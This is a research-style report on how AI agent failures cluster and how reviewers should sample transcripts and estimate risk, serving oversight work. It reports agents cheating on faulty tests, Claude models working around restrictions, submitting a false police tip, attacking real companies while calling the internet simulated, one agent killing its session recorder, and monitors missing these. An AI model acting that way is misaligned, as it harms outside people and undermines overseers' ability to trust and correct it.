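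Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbors' latest code, without labels. Every network had one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. On the first problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This is weaker evidence of copying than the planted records, because Vaid did not control which agents gained cheating neighbors. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12% of agents were cheating by the last round.

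How much cheating spread depended heavily on the situation. On the second network problem, none of the agents' 3,055 submissions was a cheat. In a separate experiment, agents who had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents who had not seen a cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the influence came from the conversation itself.

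About 80% of the 20,111 agents in the study used GPT-5.6 Luna, and the total counts each agent once per round. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the percentages may not apply to other work.

### Persistence on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes actions by Claude models on real websites, including some run by US federal, state and local agencies. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, and reached data that required a token or a fee. They also used link-shortening services to get around limits on their own web tool. Anthropic judged that these actions had minimal impact.

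Although the actions involved different sites and techniques, Anthropic attributes most of them to "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). In this respect they resemble the cheats in Vaid's experiments, where an honest agent also had to accept that it could not complete the task.

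One case fits this explanation less well. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it filled in the police tip form with an invented sighting. It had been told not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Every run with those instructions had the same gap, and the random choice of page helped determine which run sent police a false tip.

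### Rare overall, common in one situation

Four more serious incidents show how concentrated harm can be. In a September assessment, Anthropic described how Claude models had gained access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. One outside partner had built all the tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In four of the seven runs involved, Claude attacked the same company because its name resembled the fictional target's. In that incident, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records while looking for the secret it had to retrieve.

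Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. The average of seven runs in 481 million, or about one in 69 million, is misleading. Most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so those agents had little opportunity to do this kind of harm. When Anthropic recreated a misconfigured test in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. These rates may not apply to real systems, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated.

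The incidents had causes besides the misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that models had used other misconfigurations without compromising any outside system. In July, Anthropic had described three of the four incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models tended to misread evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were willing to cause harm to complete a task.

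Part of the evidence came from an experiment in which Anthropic restarted the Claude Mythos 5 run from points partway through and changed what the model could see. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the signs were unambiguous.

A shared cause can make harm much more likely without making it certain, and chance still affected individual runs. An internal research model broke into other organizations' systems and stopped after identifying them as real. The model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript. In a different cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK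 AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The same mistaken reasoning can also defeat a safeguard. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, because they too accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

### How training spreads a habit

Anthropic did not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. But there is a general way for reinforcement learning, which makes a model's higher-scoring behavior more common, to spread a habit that nobody meant to reward. Suppose that each round of training makes every kind of attempt more or less common in proportion to its reward. A formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, then gives

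change in a trait's frequency = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

For example, suppose an agent works around restrictions in 10% of its attempts. Those attempts receive an average reward of 0.55, while the others receive 0.50. After one round, the agent works around restrictions in 10.9% of attempts. If the rewards stay the same, this rises to 22% after ten rounds and over 99.9% after 100. The increase doesn't require the grader to look for workarounds, only that they occur more often in attempts that score well.

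*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this effect in a very simple simulated learner. The reward depended only on the quality of an action, but during training a trait that tended to accompany high-quality actions became more common, and one that tended to accompany low-quality actions became rarer.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, training on more varied tasks favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. In the example above, suppose developers divide 1,000 rounds equally among ten environments. A trick that works in only one of them gets 100 rounds of reinforcement. With 100 environments, it gets ten. A strategy that works everywhere gets all 1,000 rounds in both cases, and the agent may then use it in situations its developers never tested.

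Some evidence suggests that harmful actions can share a cause in practice. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers favored another. Later versions were more likely to choose the behavior the grader favored. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a tendency like this can affect all of its users.

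### One server fault, many users

A technical fault can affect many users even if the model has not changed. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic described a routing error that sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, which made the responses worse. The error affected 0.8% of requests when it began on August 5, and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

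The bad responses also clustered within users' sessions, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Anthropic reported worse responses, not destructive actions, but a fault like this could make many agents unreliable at once.

### Which harms fit which picture

Harm looks like an accident when it doesn't help the agent finish its task and it changes or disappears when the agent tries again. Examples include mistyping a folder's name in a delete command and copying a payment into the wrong row. Asking an agent for several independent answers before it acts can prevent many of these slips.

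A shared cause can explain harmful actions that help an agent complete a task or pass a test, such as cheating, bypassing an access restriction or deleting someone else's files to free up space. Training can reinforce these actions, and agents are most likely to take them when the permitted approach is blocked. Faulty instructions, misconfigured environments and server faults can also be shared causes, since they can affect many runs regardless of the agent's tendencies.

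Many harmful actions could belong to either group, and a list of them, such as the one from the audit by Rahman and colleagues, does not show why they happened. To find out, a developer could rerun each task several times from just before the harmful action, then do the same with one feature changed, such as more disk space or a clear way to stop and report the problem. If the change sharply reduces the harm, the original situation was a cause, and other runs in the same situation are probably at risk too.

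## How should reviewers sample agents' work if failures cluster?

Reviewers should spread their checks over many runs and many tasks, then read the whole run whenever a check finds a problem. If they spend the same effort on a few complete runs, they can easily miss errors concentrated in a small share of the work. Sampling is not enough for irreversible harmful actions that take a single step, so reviewers should check every one.

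### Five hundred steps out of 50,000

Suppose an agent has completed 1,000 runs of 50 steps each, 1% of the steps are bad, and a reviewer has time to read 500 steps. If the bad steps occur at random, it doesn't matter which 500 the reviewer picks, and the chance of finding at least one bad step is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%.

Now suppose that all the bad steps are in 20 of the 1,000 runs and make up half of the steps in those runs. A reviewer who reads one random step from each of 500 runs still finds a bad step more than 99% of the time, but a reviewer who reads ten whole runs does so only 18% of the time, because the other 980 runs have no bad steps.

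Statisticians measure this kind of clustering with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two steps from the same run are no more alike than two steps from different runs, and 1 if every run is either all good or all bad. (Unlike the ρ in the faulty derivation discussed earlier, this one is an ordinary correlation coefficient.) If e is the overall share of bad steps, then

ρ = (P(two steps from the same run are both bad) − e²) / (e(1 − e))

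In the example, two steps from the same run are both bad about 2% × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5% of the time, so ρ is (0.005 − 0.0001) / 0.0099, or about 0.5.

The design effect converts ρ into the price of reading several steps from the same run. For a reviewer who reads m steps from each run,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of steps read by the design effect gives the number of independent steps that would yield an equally precise estimate of the error rate.

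| How the reviewer spends 500 steps | Design effect | Equivalent independent steps | Chance of finding a bad step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step from each of 500 runs | 1 | 500 | over 99% |
| 5 random steps from each of 100 runs | about 3 | about 170 | 87% |
| All 50 steps from each of 10 runs | about 25 | about 20 | 18% |

Reviewing ten whole runs also gives a poor estimate of the true error rate, which is 1%. Most of the time the reviewer sees no bad steps and estimates zero. Otherwise at least 25 of the 500 steps are bad, and the estimate is 5% or more.

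A reviewer who spreads checks across many runs can still miss a problem confined to a single run. If the reviewer samples 500 of the 1,000 runs, they will miss it at least half the time.

### Why the errors cluster

The design effect for real agents depends on why their errors cluster. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents made errors on 3.0% of steps after a right step and 40.4% after a wrong one. If the chance of an error depends only on the previous step, the correlation between errors falls quickly, from 0.37 for neighboring steps to 0.14 for steps two apart and 0.05 for steps three apart. Reading a whole 50-step run then has a design effect of only about 2.

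But if almost the same two rates come from a mix of easy and hard tasks (45% of steps wrong on one task in ten and 0.5% on the rest), errors at any two steps in a run have a correlation of about 0.38, however far apart the steps are, and the design effect is about 20. Reviewers could distinguish the two cases with a small pilot, reading two steps from each of several hundred runs and choosing neighboring steps in some runs and distant ones in others. If distant steps go wrong together almost as often as neighboring ones, the cause probably affects the whole run.

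Reviewers who know which tasks are hard can check those more often. In the earlier mixture, where 10% of tasks have an error rate of 9.1% and the rest have a rate of 0.1%, 500 steps chosen at random contain about five errors. If the reviewer takes half of the 500 steps from the hard tasks, the sample contains about 23 errors. To estimate the overall error rate, the reviewer then has to weight each group's error rate by that group's actual share of the work.

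Outcomes can also cluster across repeated runs of the same task. In Zhao's model of METR's data, retries succeed 14% of the time on tasks at an agent's 50% horizon, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.72 between runs. Running each such task six times has a design effect of 4.6, so the six runs provide about as much information about the agent's average success rate as 1.3 runs on separate tasks.

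Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a procedure for deciding how much human review an agent needs in a particular job. They group repeated runs of one case instead of counting each run as a new case. When several cases come from the same patient, customer or site, they group those cases too and calculate the margin of error from the larger groups. If errors come from how each customer set up the agent, 500 runs for five customers may be closer to a sample of five than a sample of 500.

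### What a single step cannot show

Scattered checks can miss serious problems because many bad steps look fine on their own. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, the agent killed the process that was recording its session, and the benchmark still scored the task as solved. Many of the unsafe actions came late in long runs, when the agent was clearing files or freeing resources to keep going. A reviewer would need to know what the agent was trying to do, and what the files were, to recognize the harm.

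Suppose that reviewers recognize only 10% of bad steps when they see them alone, but always recognize them when they read the whole run. With the same budget of 500 steps, the chances of finding a problem are:

| How the reviewer spends 500 steps | Bad steps scattered | Bad steps in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step from each of 500 runs | 39% | 40% |
| All 50 steps from each of 10 runs | 99% | 18% |

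If errors are scattered, reading whole runs is clearly better, because it provides context without reducing coverage. If errors cluster as in this example, reading single steps is better unless reviewers recognize fewer than about 4% of the errors they see. This comparison overstates the advantage of single steps, though, because a reviewer usually has to read the task's instructions and a few earlier steps to judge even one. A reasonable compromise is to read a short stretch from each of many runs.

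The mistakes that are easiest to spot are often caused by earlier ones. Rahman and colleagues had AI judges sort 6,967 mistakes into fresh errors and consequences of earlier errors. Only 35% of mistakes in actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetition, were fresh errors, compared with 69% of mistakes in reasoning and 74% in memory. A reviewer who finds a rejected command should therefore read back through the earlier steps to find out what the agent wrongly believed.

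Partial checks also miss errors within a single piece of work. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed drafts by another AI model and could look up the facts behind each line. The reviewer caught none of the defective drafts with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine, which was enough to cover the whole draft. Each level had only 25 defective drafts, so the 32% and 48% figures are rough.

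When the reviewer could choose how many lookups to make, it made either none or all nine in 96% of reviews. It switched from checking nothing to checking everything as the chance of a defect rose from 2% to 5%, close to the point at which a full check became worthwhile. This is sensible if errors are scattered. But if a company tells such a reviewer that 1% of steps are bad, the reviewer may check nothing, even though half the steps in some runs are bad. The company can avoid this by fixing the number of lookups in advance.

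### Reading on after a hit

Adaptive cluster sampling gives reviewers an option between sampling single steps and sampling whole runs. The statistician Steven Thompson described it in 1990 as a method for surveying things that are rare and occur in clumps, such as a scarce species. The surveyor starts with a random sample. Whenever a sampled unit contains the target, the surveyor adds its neighbors, and continues outward from any neighbor that also contains the target.

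In an agent's work, a step's natural neighbors are the other steps in its run. In the example with 20 bad runs, a reviewer could read one step from each of 336 runs, then read the whole run whenever that step contains an error. The reviewer would read about 500 steps on average, find at least one bad run more than 97% of the time, and read about 3.4 bad runs in full. Reading ten whole runs at random would take the same effort and find an average of 0.2 bad runs.

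The combined sample exaggerates the error rate because the reviewer deliberately added steps from bad runs. About 17% of its steps would be bad, compared with a true rate of 1%. The simplest correction is to estimate the error rate from the first 336 steps alone. The reviewer can then use the opened runs to estimate how many runs have the problem. Each bad run had about a 17% chance of being opened (336/1,000 × 1/2), so 3.4 opened bad runs imply about 20 in all.

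Opening the full run whenever a sampled step is bad also shows whether errors cluster. If they are scattered, the other 49 steps contain half a bad step on average, and 61% of opened runs contain no other bad step. If they cluster as in the example, an opened run contains 24 more bad steps. After opening a few runs, the reviewer will know whether to keep doing so.

After finding a bad step, reviewers can also look for other runs with the same cause. Wang and colleagues discovered the content-filter crashes this way. They noticed that several of the runs they were reading ended in the same error message, then searched the text of all 184 runs for it. This found the 26 crashes without further reading, because each crash produced the same message.

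Anthropic widened its search in a similar way after its models broke into real companies' systems during tests. In August 2026, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. It then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked, though four incidents are a small test. A scan for internet access would also miss serious harm that didn't involve the internet.

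### Errors that last and errors that don't

When a reviewer checks an agent during a run, the chance of catching an error depends on how long the error stays visible. If the reviewer checks a random 5% of steps, they will catch an error that lasts one step 5% of the time and an error that lasts 20 steps 64% of the time (1 − 0.95^20).

Evenly spaced checks are better at catching errors that last many steps. A reviewer who checks every twentieth step, starting from a random point, always catches an error that lasts 20 steps. The chance of catching a one-step error is still 5%. An agent could work out a fixed schedule, though, so it makes sense to vary the spacing a little.

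The agent that renamed its account "Alex Turner" made both a prolonged error and a brief one. Random checks of 5% of steps would have caught its 81 turns of pointless waiting about 98% of the time, but the renaming took one step, so they would have caught it only 5% of the time. Checking the state of a system can reveal brief errors like this if their effects last. The account kept its new name, so a reviewer who inspected the list of accounts could have found the change at any later point.

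Reviewing steps afterwards can't prevent damage. Reading 5% of steps would have caught about three of the 65 unsafe actions that Rahman and colleagues found, probably after the fact. Deletions, payments and messages to outsiders therefore need approval before they take effect. The approval rule should cover every use of a permission, such as permission to delete files, not only commands that look dangerous.

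A run can also continue long after a monitor finds a problem. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which an agent reached an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged the behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. More frequent checks would have saved at most 15 minutes, while letting the reviewer pause the run before investigating could have saved much more.

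### Where in a run to look

The faults that Wang and colleagues traced typically began early and became visible much later, which is a reason to check an agent's plan before it starts work. In 13 of their 95 failed runs, something went wrong before the work had properly begun. In most of these, the agent managing a team gave the others a garbled or different task. Comparing the team's instructions with the user's request would have exposed the mistake, but checking the team's work against those instructions would not have.

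Reviewers who check early often have less evidence, though. Of the 68 failed runs that contained evidence against the error, only 32 already contained it when the fault occurred. Half of the faults in the main collection occurred after the first 18% of the run, so a single check at that point would have missed them. A better default is to check each run twice, once when the agent has written its plan and list of facts, and again before anybody relies on the result.

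Wang and colleagues also had Claude judge which controls would have reached the error in each failed run:

| Control | Share of failed runs it would have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge reading the evidence | 74% |
| A statement of the task, fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
| Rules for stopping a stalled run | 40% |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% |
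| Human review | 33% |

When Claude had to name the single most direct control, it most often chose recording the source of each fact, mainly because that would have blocked invented facts. These are judgments about past runs, mostly question-answering tasks in which no action affected an outside system. They are more useful for deciding what a reviewer should look at than for estimating how many errors the reviewer would catch.

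### How people review agents now

Many companies have avoided the sampling problem by keeping runs short. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the developers of 86 agent systems in regular or pilot use between July and October 2025. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent took about ten steps or fewer before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. Of the 31 who described how they evaluated their agents, 74% relied on people to check the work and 52% used an AI judge. The respondents came largely from the researchers' own networks. Agents also now work alone for much longer, so current figures may be very different.

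Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 development teams. Those that used AI judges combined them with human review. The judge scored its confidence in each output. Experts read the low-confidence outputs, and the team checked a random sample of the high-confidence ones, which can reveal mistakes that the judge approved with high confidence.

Chatrath and colleagues calculated how much work this kind of selection can save. They had 16 AI systems answer 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system stated its confidence, and they assumed that a clinician would review every answer below a confidence threshold. They chose the threshold using half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

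GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to show with 95% confidence that at least 76% of final answers would be right, reviewers had to check 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Claude Sonnet 5's. Claude Sonnet 5's confidence in its answers was a better guide to its mistakes. It was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4.

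With that 29.6% of cases reviewed, an estimated 86% of Claude Sonnet 5's final answers were right. Reviewing the same share at random would have given about 78%, based on the model's accuracy on the first half of the cases. Fourteen of the 16 systems met the target with between 21% and 68% of cases reviewed. One met it only when every case was reviewed, and one failed to meet it.

However, no clinicians took part. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, even on the cases that were hardest for agents. If those cases are also hard for people, more review would be needed. The method also sends reviewers few of the mistakes that agents make confidently, so an agent that is confident in a false belief could escape review on every case the belief affects.

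Inside AI companies, people read a far smaller share of agents' work. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, AI systems filter and summarize the flags, and people then read about 50 of the transcripts. People therefore read about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and one in every one to two million transcripts overall. OpenAI's published figures imply that monitors escalated between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its internal coding runs for human review.

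Reading 50 transcripts at random instead would not be enough to find rare failures. If all 50 were clean, a reviewer could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 6% of transcripts had a problem. It would be better to group the flagged transcripts by task, tool and apparent cause, and choose the 50 by taking a few from each group. Companies also need to read a random sample of transcripts that no monitor flagged, since reviewers can't find what the monitors miss by reading only flagged ones.

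Clustering makes a problem harder to find in a small sample, but it can make a large number of known failures much quicker to deal with. If one misconfigured test had caused 5,000 flags, reading a handful could be enough to find it, and fixing it would stop the rest. Pistillo and colleagues warn that if an incident produced that many flags, reviewers who read 50 a week would need years to clear them, but this assumes they would have to treat each flag as a separate problem.

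Companies also know little about how often human reviewers miss problems. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate the human part of its review process. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. Airports already test security screeners this way, by adding images of fake weapons to their X-ray displays. The flaws planted in agents' work should follow the patterns of real failures, and some should be spread across a whole run so that each step looks reasonable on its own.

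The best plan depends on which pattern of failure a reviewer is looking for:

| Failure pattern | Where to check | After finding a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered slips | Any random steps, or whole runs if steps need context | Correct the slip and continue sampling |
| Errors concentrated in hard tasks | A few steps from many tasks, with extra checks on tasks known to be hard | Read other runs of the same task |
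| A false belief or cascade within a run | The plan, evenly spaced steps in many runs, and the result before anyone uses it | Read the whole run, back to the first fault |
| A shared fault in instructions, software or training | Runs from every model version, configuration and period | Search all runs for the same signs |
| Invented results and other faults that look right step by step | Some complete runs, compared with the evidence, especially where no automatic test exists | Check the agent's other claims against their sources |
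| Irreversible actions | Every such action, before it takes effect | Pause the run and look for similar attempts elsewhere |

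## How far off are risk estimates that assume independence?

Estimates that assume independence can be wrong by a factor of ten for a small test, a factor of fifty for the worst day of a large deployment, and more for rare catastrophes. When failures cluster, assuming independence overstates how informative tests are and understates how severe bad days are. But it also overstates the chance of having any failures at all. It does not change the average number of failures expected.

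### Three hundred clean runs

Suppose an agent completes 300 test runs without a harmful failure. If it failed in 1% of runs and the runs were independent, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99^300, or just under 5%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. For larger or smaller tests, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

Now suppose the 300 runs were ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and attempts at the same task always ended the same way. The test would then contain only 30 separate results, so the limit would rise to about 10%, and even a hundred attempts at each task would not lower it.

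Real agents fall between these extremes. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran two OpenAI models with web search 64 times on each question from the GAIA benchmark. The intraclass correlation between attempts ranged from 0.30, for GPT-4o on the hardest questions, to 0.77, for GPT-5 on the easiest. Suppose that an agent never fails on most tasks and fails with some fixed probability on a few faulty ones. The correlation is then close to that probability, and ten clean attempts at each of 30 tasks would put the limit at about 3% if the correlation were 0.30 and about 7.5% if it were 0.77. The measured correlations are for right and wrong answers, though, and harmful actions may cluster more or less.

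The limit also depends on which tasks it covers. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar ones. For the 30 tasks in the test, the 1% limit still holds if each attempt is independent once the task is fixed. The 10% limit applies to new tasks, which are usually what a developer cares about before a release.

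Different questions can be related too. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large, as if the test had about a ninth as many questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the increase was only 10%. Miller therefore recommends calculating standard errors from groups of related questions, and warns against counting repeated answers to one question as separate observations.

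Assuming independence is an easy mistake to make. Mustahsan and colleagues study how strongly repeated attempts at a task agree, yet they recommend a confidence interval that divides by the total number of attempts, which treats those attempts as independent. If an agent succeeded on half of 30 tasks and got the same result on all ten attempts at each task, their formula would give a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, while the correct figure is about 9.

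However, their advice on how to divide test runs between tasks and repeats is sound. For 400 runs, they calculate that 100 tasks with four attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 attempts each. That figure assumes a higher correlation between repeats than they found in any of their GAIA tests, but the reduction would still be about 60% at the lowest correlation they measured.

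Assuming independence can also be too cautious. Two models usually find the same questions hard, so a comparison on the same questions is more precise than it would be if their scores were independent. In Miller's example, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, comparing them question by question halves the variance of the difference. (The paper says it falls by a third, because of an arithmetic slip.)

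### Ten thousand runs a day

Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day and fail in 0.1% of them on average. If the failures are independent, there are about ten a day. But the average would be the same if a shared fault, such as a bad software update, broke 1,000 runs on one day in every 100 and the agents never failed on the other 99.

| | Independent failures | Shared fault on one day in 100 |
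|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 10 | 10 |
| Days with at least one failure | over 99.99% | 1% |
| Failures on the worst day of a typical year | about 20 | about 1,000 |
| Years with at least one failure | practically all | 97% |

A team that can investigate and repair 20 failures a day would fall behind on the independent failures less than once a year. With the shared fault, the same team would have nothing to do on most days and then face a thousand failures at once, which is 50 days of work. One investigation might be enough to find the cause, but if the failures were wrong payments, somebody would still have to reverse each one.

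Doubling the team would help much less than stopping the agents quickly. On the bad day, a failure occurs about every minute and a half. If the company noticed the fault and paused all its agents within an hour, it would have about 40 failures to repair. Independence is therefore a poor assumption for deciding how many people to have on call or whether the company needs a way to pause all its agents.

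When a single failure would be a disaster, assuming independence overstates the daily risk instead. It predicts at least one failure practically every day, whereas with the shared fault 99% of days have none. Over a year the difference nearly disappears, because the shared fault is very likely to cause failures on at least one day.

With 10,000 runs a day, even a correlation too small to notice in testing can matter. A correlation of 0.001 between runs on the same day makes the variance of the daily number of failures 11 times as large as it would be if runs were independent. In the example, the correlation is about 0.1, which raises the standard deviation from about three failures to about 100.

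If the company did all 300 test runs on a single day, there would be a 99% chance of seeing no failures because the fault was absent that day. Doing one test run a day for 300 days would lower the chance of missing the fault to 74%.

Actual faults can last much longer than a day. *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on Anthropic's status page, reports that a routing error made some of Claude Sonnet 4's responses worse from August 5 to September 4. An estimate based on the error's first days would have been about twenty times too low for its worst hour. A second bug overlapped with the first from August 26 and affected some Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 requests.

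### A clean record so far

If an agent's failure rate is constant and already known, a clean record says nothing new about the future. Usually the rate is unknown, and a clean record is evidence that it is low. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how strong that evidence is for somebody who starts out knowing almost nothing about the rate. After a time t₀ without failure,

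P(no failure for a further time t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The chance of another clean period as long as the first is therefore only 50%. Counting in runs instead of hours, an agent with 1,000 clean runs has about a 99.9% chance of getting through the next one, but only a 9% chance of getting through the next 10,000. (The formula is METR's success curve with β = 1 and a horizon equal to the length of the clean record.)

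When an agent has had no failures so far in a run, its risk of failing at the next step may be lower, higher or the same as at the start, depending on why agents fail. The table uses three of the earlier models of a 100-step run: a constant risk, the mix of easy and hard tasks, and contamination without repair, in which a mistake that is not yet visible puts every later step at risk.

| Model | Chance of passing the first 50 steps | Risk at step 51 after passing | Chance of then passing the next 50 |
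|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% risk | 61% | 1% | 61% |
| Easy and hard tasks | 86% | 0.11% | 95% |
| Hidden contamination | 43% | 2.5% | 26% |

With a mix of easy and hard tasks, a run that has reached step 50 is almost certainly on an easy one, which is a reason to trust that run but not the next, which may be on a hard task. With hidden contamination, about half of the runs that still look fine at step 50 already contain the mistake that will make them fail. With the earlier 25% repair rate, the risk would soon level off, and a clean record would again be of little use in predicting failure.

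A reviewer can tell the last two cases apart by stopping some runs that look fine at step 50 and inspecting their files, notes and assumptions. Counting visible failures would not be enough. The same problem arises between runs if an agent keeps a memory from one run to the next. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), point out that a software fault can corrupt a program's internal state before it affects any output. They add that testers need even more data if the chance of failure changes over time, because they have to estimate it separately for each stage of operation.

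An agent's past record is also weaker evidence of its reliability after an update. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much reliability the system could lose as a result. Somebody has to run the repaired system for a long time to be confident that the repair has done no harm. A company that replaces its agents' model every few months may never build a long record for any one version.

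### Catastrophes too rare to test for

Some engineers have to show that failures are far rarer than any of these tests could establish. Littlewood and Strigini cite a common requirement that passenger aircraft have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They calculate that even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met this standard would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. But by their formula, someone who starts out knowing almost nothing about a system would need to see it run for a billion hours without failure before giving it an even chance of lasting another billion.

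Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion by calculating how long testers would wait for one failure. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in a ten-hour flight, the average wait is ten billion hours, or more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years.

Finding and fixing faults does not shorten the wait enough, because the common faults appear first and the remaining ones are rare. Between the 40th and 130th failures of one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Data from some other large systems suggested that about a third of their faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

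Other evidence helps only a little. If a company's first ten products all met an extreme reliability standard, and an assessor began with no opinion about its methods, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next product will too. They argue that combining such a record with failure-free tests still falls far short of showing that a product is this reliable. To be confident of extreme reliability after a feasible test, an assessor must already have been nearly that confident, with good reason.

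Assuming independence makes joint failures look very rare, because multiplying two moderate failure rates gives a tiny one. Butler and Finelli show why a test with no joint failures cannot justify the assumption. Suppose each of three versions of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, and the system fails if two of them fail together. If the versions are independent, that should happen about three times in ten billion hours. If the true rate is once in ten million hours, the system is over 300 times less reliable than that estimate implies, yet a test lasting 100 years would probably see no joint failure.

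AI developers have some advantages that aircraft engineers did not. They can run many copies of an agent and simulate situations faster than they arise. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testing can work for a system that seldom has to act and can be tested quickly. Suppose an agent faces a certain dangerous decision 1,000 times a year. Three million simulations without an error would bound the error rate at one in a million decisions, or one error in 1,000 years. But the simulations would have to be realistic and as varied as real cases. Three million variations on 30 scenarios would have the same weakness as 300 runs of 30 tasks.

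### Forecasting the worst prompt

A newer approach tries to predict rare failures from near misses. A model that refuses a dangerous request nearly every time may still have a small chance of complying, and developers can measure that chance even if no test produces a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it the elicitation probability, p, and convert it to a score:

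ψ = −log(−log p)

They then plot the scores of the ten riskiest test prompts against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher, fit a straight line and extend it. To forecast the score of the riskiest of 100,000 prompts, they read the line's value at a share of one in 100,000.

They tested this mainly on automatically written requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was about a factor of 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

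Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in n requests. If request i has probability p_i, they calculate it as

1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n)

This calculation allows some requests to be much riskier than others, but treats the answers as independent once each request's probability is fixed. With 100,000 requests that each have a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%, although no single request is dangerous. A server fault that raised every probability on the same day would break the independence assumption and make harmful answers come in bursts, as in the example of 10,000 runs.

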